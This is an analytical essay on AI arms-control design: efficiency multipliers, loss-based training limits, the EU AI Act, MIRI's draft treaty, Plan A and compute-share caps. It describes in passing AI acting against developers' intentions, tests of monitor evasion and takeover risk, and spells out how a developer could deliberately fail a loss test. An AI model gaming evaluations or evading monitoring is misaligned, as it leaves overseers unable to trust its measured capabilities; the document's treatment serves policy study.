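The naval precedent shows that rivals can agree on an exchange rate that has little scientific basis, but cruisers were a much easier case. Each side could see the other's ships and learn the calibre of their guns. A cruiser took years to build, and the State Department proposed keeping each one in service for 20, so negotiators in 1929 could work out roughly what both fleets would look like in 1936. Nobody could set a similar schedule for algorithmic efficiency, because over six years a yearly gain of 2.1× multiplies it by about 86, while a yearly gain of 6× multiplies it by more than 46,000.

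If the United States decided that light cruisers were the better choice, Article 18 let it trade three heavy cruisers for light ones and end up with nearly the same fleet as Britain. This gave it some protection against a bad exchange rate between the two types. A state that suspects its rival of greatly understating its multiplier has no such option, because it can match the rival's chip allowance but can't copy its secret methods.

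Relations between the parties also matter. Andrade (1966) concluded in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* that disarmament conferences were less likely to succeed when the antagonism between nations was more fundamental. In 1930, neither the United States nor Britain seriously expected to fight the other. Naval Gazing attributes the success in London mainly to a determination not to repeat the failure at Geneva and to an economic collapse that severely strained government budgets. Both governments wanted to save money on ships. American and Chinese AI companies are still increasing their spending on compute, so there is no similar pressure to save money for now.

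A crude multiplier could still work if both states preferred an imperfect agreement to none. Suppose A has 1,000 chips and thinks B's methods are twice as efficient as its own, while B admits to a multiplier of only 1.25. If both insisted on exact parity, A would allow B 500 chips and B would demand 800. But suppose A would sign any agreement that left it with at least 80 percent of B's effective compute, by A's estimate, and B would sign if it had at least 75 percent of A's, by B's estimate. A could then accept up to 625 chips for B, which is more than the 600 B would require.

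States A and B might settle on limits of 1,000 and 610 chips, which imply a multiplier of about 1.6. Neither side would believe that multiplier, but the agreement wouldn't need to mention it, and each government could justify the limits at home in its own way. The London negotiators seem to have done something similar when they started from the totals they wanted.

There is room for a deal whenever the two estimates differ by no more than the two sides' combined tolerance:

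m₁ / m₂ ≤ 1 / (s_A × s_B)

Here m₁ is A's estimate of B's multiplier and m₂ is B's own figure. The smallest fraction of B's effective compute that A would accept having is s_A, which is 0.80 in the example, and the smallest fraction of A's that B would accept is s_B, which is 0.75. The right-hand side is therefore about 1.67, and the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.6, just within that limit. If A thought that B's multiplier was 6, it would allow B at most 208 chips, and no number of chips would satisfy both states.

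Negotiators can make a deal easier to reach by reducing the disagreement about the multiplier or by making both sides more tolerant of error. An inspector with confidential access might reduce the disagreement. Both sides might tolerate more error if they fear what unrestricted competition could produce, because a state that expects a catastrophe without a deal will accept a less favourable ratio.

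Any such rate would need frequent revision. If B's methods improved 2.83× a year and A's 2.1×, B would gain about 35 percent on A each year. An agreement that gave exact parity at signing would leave A below its 80 percent minimum after about nine months. The London cruiser limits lasted until the end of 1936, but AI negotiators would have to start on the next agreement almost as soon as they signed the first.

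## Could a shared test of pretraining loss replace the multiplier?

Researchers infer a model's effective compute from how well it performs. Two states that can't agree on a multiplier could skip the inference and limit performance itself. For pretraining, the obvious measure is loss, the model's average error in predicting text. The reference algorithm's scaling law connects the two:

E = (A / (L − L₀))^(1/α)

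E is effective compute, L is the model's loss, and L₀, A and α are the reference algorithm's constants. A lower loss always means more effective compute, so capping effective compute is equivalent to setting a minimum loss. Enforcing that minimum doesn't require a reference algorithm or any knowledge of how much compute a run used or how good its methods were.

Better methods would not weaken a limit on pretraining loss as they weaken a compute cap. A state whose methods became three times as efficient would still have to stop at the permitted loss, which it would reach with a third of the compute. Developers can also measure loss during a run and stop at the limit. Heim and Koessler objected that nobody knows a run's effective compute for certain until it ends. An unequal ratio, such as 2 to 1, would still need a reference algorithm to translate a gap in loss into that ratio.

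### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for loss as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. He uses the term log-perplexity for loss. OpenAI had tested 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token was 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities after another small drop in loss, to between 0.70 and 0.68.

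He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. David Manheim quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) and reports that OpenAI staff quickly said they were not making a specific proposal.

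Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. But disclosing a loss harms a developer much less than disclosing the evidence behind a multiplier, because a loss shows only how good a model is, not how the developer made it.

### More compute or better methods?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed OpenAI's data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times. A model with a loss of 0.76 would be almost three years from the start of Pachocki's range at the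 slower pace and less than five months from it at the faster pace.

The exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling-law paper gives a rough idea of what the two slopes mean. Starting from a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 takes about 1.6 times as much effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 takes about 45 times as much. These figures are only illustrative, since the exponent comes from web text rather than OpenAI's code and assumes that loss can fall to zero.

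Even if the 45-fold figure were right, we couldn't tell from the curve how much of it came from better methods. OpenAI could have used four times the compute with methods 11 times as efficient, or 15 times the compute with methods three times as efficient. Separating the two would require the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which Raschka (2026) wished for in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A loss limit can work without this information, but predicting when a rival will reach the limit requires it.

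In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw offers a mundane explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research and then increased compute in several steps. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks other explanations should have to improve on it.

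A shared loss test fits the flat part of the curve well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, and METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The sevenfold acceleration therefore partly reflects how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved before.

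The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index show no matching acceleration. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length. OpenAI's earlier progress might have come mainly from this skill and its recent progress from pretraining, while overall capability rose steadily. Techkoll stresses that this is a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. If it is right, a loss test would have missed most of OpenAI's progress for about three years.

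### What a loss limit would miss

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not register the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports as follows:

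| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

At about nine index points for each tenfold increase in compute, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is equivalent to almost 300 times the compute. Epoch AI gives o3 a slightly lower score of 147, and its public figures put the gap at about 17 points, still nearly 80 times the compute. The loss test does not show this gap. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

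A loss limit of 0.88 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. An arms agreement needs an upper bound, because it has to guarantee that permitted models are not too strong.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a developer could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could therefore defeat its purpose if states adopted it because they feared losing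 control of AI.

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a loss limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, he took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their capability scores to release date and the loss of the pretrained model each was built on. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace would continue under the limit.

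Using the same conversion as for o3, a gain of 6.9 points a year equals roughly six times the compute every year. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading closed models, especially once a limit makes post-training the only way to improve them. Developers would probably then put more effort into post-training, and progress at a fixed loss might be faster than he found.

Pretraining research would also continue. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Anthropic's warning that laboratories could use time at a limit to find better ways to train. If efficiency tripled each year, a state that waited two years at the limit would have methods nine times as efficient when it resumed or withdrew. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, adds that China might steal the accumulated methods and end the pause suddenly. He prefers caps on compute, although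 better methods would accumulate under those too.

Kaplan would combine loss with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working in the laboratories would check the figures. The capability score would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss misses, but it would also bring back the problems of benchmarks, including that scores depend on how long a tester lets the model think.

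### Why two laboratories' losses are not comparable

Loss is an average over tokens, and each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The more tokens a tokenizer makes from a text, the easier each one is to predict, so the average loss is lower. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's would look closer to any fixed limit than they really are.

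Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with errors adding up to 225. (A byte stores one English letter.) Loss is the average error per token, so if one model's tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 300, the first model has a loss of 0.90 and the second 0.75. This gap comes entirely from how the tokenizers divide the text, yet it is as large as the one between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

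Dividing by the length of the text removes the problem:

loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

Both models then have a loss of 0.225 per byte. OpenAI staff were right that the adjustment is easy. Manheim complained that a company proposing a common rule should have made the adjustment itself, instead of leaving its competitors to explain why the rule was unfair. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI may not even have adjusted its own series, although it changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Anthropic and OpenAI also used different test data, so Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

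Measuring loss per byte leaves open which text to use. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact. He also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better on OpenAI's test. For open-weight models, Ivanov found that different mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous material gave much the same result, though results from individual datasets agreed less well.

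Language could matter more between the United States and China. In DeepSeek's tests, Llama 3.1 405B was slightly better than V3 at predicting a mostly English collection, but V3 was far ahead on Chinese exams. V3 might well have come out ahead at predicting a Chinese text. Negotiators would have to agree on a mixture of languages, and each side would want more of whatever text made its own models look weak. Negotiators also could not count bytes of each language equally, because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes.

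### Failing the test on purpose

Companies normally want to do well on tests, and leaked questions inflate their scores. Under a loss limit, a leak could make a model look either more or less capable than it is. A model that had accidentally seen the test text during training would have a misleadingly low loss and might break the limit without being any more capable. A developer that knew the text in advance could also train its model to predict that text badly, to stay within the limit.

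It could also do this without seeing the text. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it can be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

The developer could easily build a subtler version by multiplying every probability the model assigns by 0.9 and giving the remaining tenth to tokens that never occur in real text. The model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, but its loss would rise by about 0.105, the equivalent of eight months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace. The developer would ignore the added tokens when using the model and lose nothing. An inspector who could see the full list of probabilities would catch this trick, but might miss a more sophisticated one.

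Loss can mislead even when nobody cheats, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower loss is not always the more accurate one. A model that is right more often can have a higher loss if it is extremely confident when it is wrong. Manheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though he agrees that sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial.

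### What two states would have to add

Pachocki addressed developers, which may have some reason to trust each other's figures or accept a common auditor. Rival states would need a test that works even if the other side is trying to fail it.

The test text would have to be secret and new. The developer could first record a digital fingerprint of the model, which would reveal any later change, and each state could then write half of the text shortly before the test. Testing would take little compute: a model with 450 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to process 25 million tokens, less than a millionth of the compute in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To prevent inspectors from copying the model and the developer from copying the text, the test would have to run on an isolated computer that both sides trusted and that released only the final loss.

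Some passages are harder to predict than others, so loss would vary with each new text. To adjust for this, the parties could run one old open-weight model on every new text and define the limit relative to its loss. This would reintroduce a reference, but a much less contentious one than a reference algorithm, because both sides could download the model and check the result.

Inspectors would also have to supervise training runs. If they could choose when during a run to copy the model to the trusted computer and test it, the developer would find it harder to prepare a deliberately weakened version. Inspectors would see the run's loss and perhaps its length without learning the methods behind it. They would still have to guard against training choices that raise the measured loss without making the model less useful.

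The hardest task would be showing that the tested model was the strongest one. Both companies' published curves include internal models that are not on sale, so testing only public products would miss the best results. A state could present a permitted model for testing and train a better one elsewhere. Testing the first model would not reveal the second, so inspectors would have to account for enough of the country's chips to rule out a large secret training run.

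The parties would still need an estimate of efficiency to know how large a run to look for. If reaching the limit took 10²⁶ FLOP when the states signed, and methods improved 3× a year, a secret run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could reach it three years later. At 6× a year, 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough. The parties could at least be cautious and search for the smaller run, since the estimate would affect how closely inspectors had to look, not how much compute either state could keep.

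## How do existing rules and proposed agreements cope with changing efficiency?

Inspectors looking for a secret training run need an estimate of efficiency even if the agreement limits only loss. Other rules and proposals also need an estimate, though not always for inspections. Some set a numerical threshold and give somebody the power to change it. Others try to stop efficiency from improving, make everyone's methods public, or limit a quantity in which the efficiency multiplier cancels out.

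### Rules in force or already tried

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 counts raw compute. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers may train models above this threshold, but they must assess them for serious risks, report incidents and protect them from theft. The count covers fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pretraining.

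Efficiency gains let strong models stay below a compute threshold like this one, as DeepSeek V3 did while the less efficient Llama 3.1 405B exceeded it. The Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold, and names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its benchmark scores or number of users, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it should not be designated.

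If efficiency grows faster than expected, the compute threshold goes out of date, but the European Commission can still act against a particular model because it has legal authority over companies that sell AI in the EU. No institution has similar authority over both the United States and China.

California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning, as a commenter on a MIRI post noted. backslashN points out that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that, even with post-training included. Some of them may therefore fall outside California's definition. The MIRI commenter suspected that lawmakers chose such thresholds for political feasibility rather than on the basis of a safety analysis.

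Anthropic once used effective compute in its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The October 2024 version kept the factor of four. It defined a K-fold rise as the improvement in performance that would come from multiplying the initial training compute by K, but acknowledged that how to measure this was an open research question.

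A trigger of this kind adjusts automatically to faster progress. If effective compute grows 10× a year, Anthropic would have to test about every seven months. If efficiency improved 6× a year instead of 3×, with no change in the growth of hardware and spending, the interval would fall to a little over five months. Anthropic also did not have to negotiate with anyone, because it was comparing its new models with its own earlier ones.

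Heim and Koessler thought effective compute was best suited to this sort of internal use, but Anthropic has since moved away from it. Version 3 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, relies on regular risk reports about its models. Scheduled reports don't need a multiplier to trigger them, though somebody still has to judge how dangerous the models are.

### A low limit and a ban on better methods

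MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025 and restated its proposal in a *Summary* (2026) the following May. The draft sets three thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
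| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, using listed methods only |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

It also settles one of the counting disputes that complicated the arithmetic for V3. Developers must count the actual number of operations in the format they used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

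The draft is meant to keep the multiplier fixed so that nobody has to negotiate over it. It bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would check every monitored run against a list of approved techniques. The list would limit what a run could achieve and help enforce the ban, because a new technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

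MIRI describes the 10²⁴ FLOP limit as a gamble that the methods and data available before the agreement can't produce superintelligence with that much compute. It assumed that the agreement would take effect one to two years after the draft and that efficiency would improve about 3× a year until then. A run at the limit would then match a run of 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods available when MIRI wrote the draft. At 6× a year, the equivalent after two years would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. MIRI noted that recent progress looked much faster than 3× a year, and its later estimate of the catch-up rate would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year.

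After the agreement took effect, the outcome would depend on how well the research ban worked. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Running at full speed, such a cluster would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. If research continued in secret and efficiency tripled each year, then after three years the same cluster could achieve in 27 days what first took 730. If efficiency grew 6× a year, it would take less than four days. One reader of MIRI's post thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 can perform that many operations in about 27 hours, and no inspector could enforce a limit that low.

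The draft allows the thresholds to be lowered. The head of its technical body could change them at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The procedure is therefore fast enough for a technical surprise that worries both governments, but it can't resolve a dispute between them. A state that had secretly found better methods would have a reason to use its veto, because a lower threshold would take away its advantage.

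MIRI concedes that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argues that if governments limited only compute, AI would keep improving through better algorithms until they had to monitor ordinary computers. The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities. The technical body could also authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as safety testing or self-driving vehicles. MIRI argues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so inspectors could rely largely on interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering.

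The exemptions would protect a lot of useful work, but their boundary would be hard to draw. A better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one, and officials would have to decide whether it was before anybody had tried it at scale. The ban would probably have to cover some research with harmless aims, because the efficiency gain is the same whatever the researcher's purpose.

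### Making the methods public

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a scenario. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the agreement delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

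*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes an arrangement in which anyone could see the training code, model designs and scaling results that a laboratory's own researchers can see, and could run the same experiments. The finished models would stay locked away, even from the researchers. Outsiders, including competitors, could check directly whether a company was using a method that the parties had agreed to ban. Cotra calls this a great simplification, drawing on experience with METR's study of the leading companies, which had to rely on questionnaires and redacted answers.

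If everyone can use the same methods, the two states' multipliers roughly cancel and an agreement can limit hardware directly. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a rule that lets the production of computing hardware and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. Publishing the methods also removes the problem of proving a multiplier to a rival without revealing the method behind it.

The parties would not be allowed to use everything they published. In the scenario, a consortium of countries decides which new algorithms are too dangerous, and most progress is supposed to come from bigger training runs. This creates a gap between the multiplier a state is using and the one it could have the day it broke the agreement. If published methods improved 3× a year for three years and the consortium allowed nobody to adopt them, a state that then broke the agreement could multiply its effective compute by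 27 without inventing anything or buying more chips.

Tom Davidson makes this criticism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* and also considers growth in hardware. He quotes the plan's supplement on compute, in which the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, roughly 100-fold in total, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks, and by 2040 it might take less than a day.

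Plan A is meant to protect against this by letting each side destroy the other's data centres. American chips would sit in Mongolia and need regular permission signals from China to keep working, while Chinese chips would sit in Canada and need signals from the United States. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return, and by then much of its economy would depend on them. A defector might also copy its best models elsewhere before the strike.

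He leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which states freeze hardware and let algorithms improve slowly. If the algorithmic improvements proved unsafe, states could add chips later, whereas a state that already had a vast stock of chips would be reluctant to destroy it. However, algorithms leak to undeclared projects more easily than hardware does. Systems improved through software may also be harder to supervise than larger ones that reason in plain language.

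Forethought's earlier notes on scale-dependent algorithms raise another difficulty for Plan A. If many improvements are worth more in larger runs, restricting algorithms while compute keeps growing may not work well. The consortium might approve a method that looked modest in small tests, then find it far more powerful once the permitted runs were 100 times larger. MIRI's draft is less exposed to this problem because it also limits the size of runs.

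Some critics would prefer to keep dangerous methods secret. One, in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, proposed treating advanced AI research like nuclear secrets, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. The reply was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would happen once both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, since each could then run it secretly. Publishing the methods wouldn't remove that danger, but neither government would have to guess what its rival knew.

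Cotra acknowledges that publication would also help the follower. It would wipe out valuable company secrets and require the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. The hardware plan would narrow that lead even more. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 percent, compared with 80 and 8 percent before the deal. The US advantage would fall from tenfold to less than twofold.

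*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* counts easier entry for newcomers as a benefit because it would leave power over AI less concentrated. Davidson worries about China winning a later race, but still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of a Chinese win. The plan also lets each country store a reserve of chips in the old proportions, which would restore the 10 to 1 ratio if both sides destroyed their working data centres, but China would keep the published methods. To accept the plan, an American government would therefore have to fear uncontrolled AI more than losing its lead. Salib's point that China would refuse permanent second place suggests why Beijing might like the deal better than Washington would.

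### Limiting the share spent on improving AI

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a measure that companies could start sooner than Plan A, which Larsen and Dean also helped write. It would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. Compute used for serving customers, safety research and monitoring for misuse would not count towards the cap.

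Larsen and Dean suggest that a company record every job on its chips, convert its use of different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the totals every two weeks and have an outside auditor check them. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute going to capabilities from 66 percent to 20 percent and gives most of the difference to customers.

The multiplier drops out of such a limit. If R is the compute spent on improving capabilities and C is the total, the share is

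(m × R) / (m × C) = R / C

No error in the negotiators' multiplier would therefore change whether a company was complying. Negotiators would not need a reference algorithm, and a company would not have to reveal how good its methods were.

Efficiency still affects what the cap achieves. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 percent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If a company's total effective compute grew 10× a year, including 3× from efficiency, the 15 percent share would provide as much effective compute in less than eight months as the 66 percent share did before the cut. If efficiency grew 6× a year instead, this would take less than six months. The cap would still slow research, but it would not hold it at a fixed level.

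Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable.

The delay depends on how much research progress depends on compute. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow the intelligence explosion about sixfold, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, a 4.4-fold cut would slow it by a factor of about three, with a range of 2.2 to 3.8. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Setting the cap as a share therefore keeps the efficiency estimate out of the rule, but forecasting the rule's effect still requires one. *Forecasting AI Time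 Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* likewise assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute, and its model rules out a runaway process driven by software alone. If one is possible, a cap on research compute may cause less delay than the model implies.

Disputes about what counts as capability work are harder to avoid. Research that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, and Larsen and Dean admit that they can't separate the two cleanly. They would count anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capability work. Customer conversations would also count as capability work if the company later trained on them.

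Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent, or 1.4 times as much as it claimed. Published efficiency multipliers have much larger errors. But the 6 percent estimate assumes that auditors can see what each job is for, and Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute even during its friendly assessment by METR. A company could also do some of its research on someone else's chips.

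Limiting research to the same percentage of each state's compute would preserve the existing gap between them. If the United States has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China, a 15 percent cap would still allow it 1.35 to 1.8 times China's total compute for research alone. Washington might find this attractive, but Beijing would probably ask for a higher percentage for itself, and the two would then be negotiating a parity ratio again.

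### How long could a compute agreement hold?

In December 2026, Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute started an argument about whether rules and agreements based on compute could last. backslashN pointed out that Plan A can safely publish new algorithms only because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller clusters matter, and the point at which unmonitored compute becomes dangerous might be close or "maybe already here".

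Another forum user, 2001zhaozhao, drew the narrower conclusion that a pause could not last as long as Plan A's authors had assumed. The disclosure suggested to this user that frontier models take less compute than people thought, and also that better algorithms are easier to find. These affect the length of a pause in different ways. If a dangerous model would take C_d operations when the agreement begins, and undeclared chips could supply C_u, the time until those chips are enough is

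T = ln(C_d / C_u) / ln g

where g is the yearly gain in efficiency and the number of undeclared chips stays the same. Suppose that C_u is 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency improves 3× a year. If C_d is 3 × 10²⁶, the agreement has about three years. Cutting C_d to a quarter of that, roughly the size of Nesov's correction for the Claude Opus 4 models, takes 15 months off. Easier algorithms would also raise g. At 6× a year, the lower figure for C_d leaves little more than a year.

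Nesov replied that a developer would probably still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5.0. Matching Fable 5.2 would take more, and he expects the model that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 to take perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the real danger begins with that model, the same calculation at 3× a year gives more than four and a half years.

Nesov is right that the disclosure doesn't by itself make compute limits useless, but his reply doesn't help a negotiator much, because nobody knows which model will be the first dangerous one. MIRI allows for this uncertainty by setting its limit at 10²⁴, a hundredth of 10²⁶. If the research ban failed completely, even that margin would last only about four years with efficiency gains of 3× a year, or two and a half years at 6×.

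A single invention could also use up much of the time at once. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the Transformer was worth a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at 3× a year. A participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that sudden jumps that work with little compute have been rare, and sees no reason to expect more of them under the plan. Most of the Transformer's advantage appeared only in large runs, which supports this claim. But it is less reassuring for Plan A than for a stricter limit, because under Plan A any jump that did work with little compute would be published and reach everyone on the same day.

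The number of undeclared chips also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large data centres. One contributor to the scenario prefers a variant that keeps the world's supply of compute small so that algorithms advance more slowly, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. That is far longer than the examples above, so it depends on tight compute limits bringing g well below its recent rate. Barnett found that many past innovations needed very little compute, which is a reason to doubt that the limits would slow g that much.

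| Design | What it measures | Estimate it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training FLOP of a model, as a presumption that officials can override | How much compute a highly capable model needs, revised as methods improve |
| Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 policies | Rise in effective compute since the last round of tests | How much extra compute a given improvement in performance is worth |
| MIRI's draft agreement | FLOP per run, size of unmonitored clusters and methods used | Efficiency gains before the agreement starts, and how far the research ban stops them afterwards |
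| Plan A | Growth in computing hardware, and which published methods are in use | How soon published methods would make undeclared chips dangerous |
| Cap on the capabilities share | Percentage of compute spent on making AI more capable | How much a cut in research compute slows progress |
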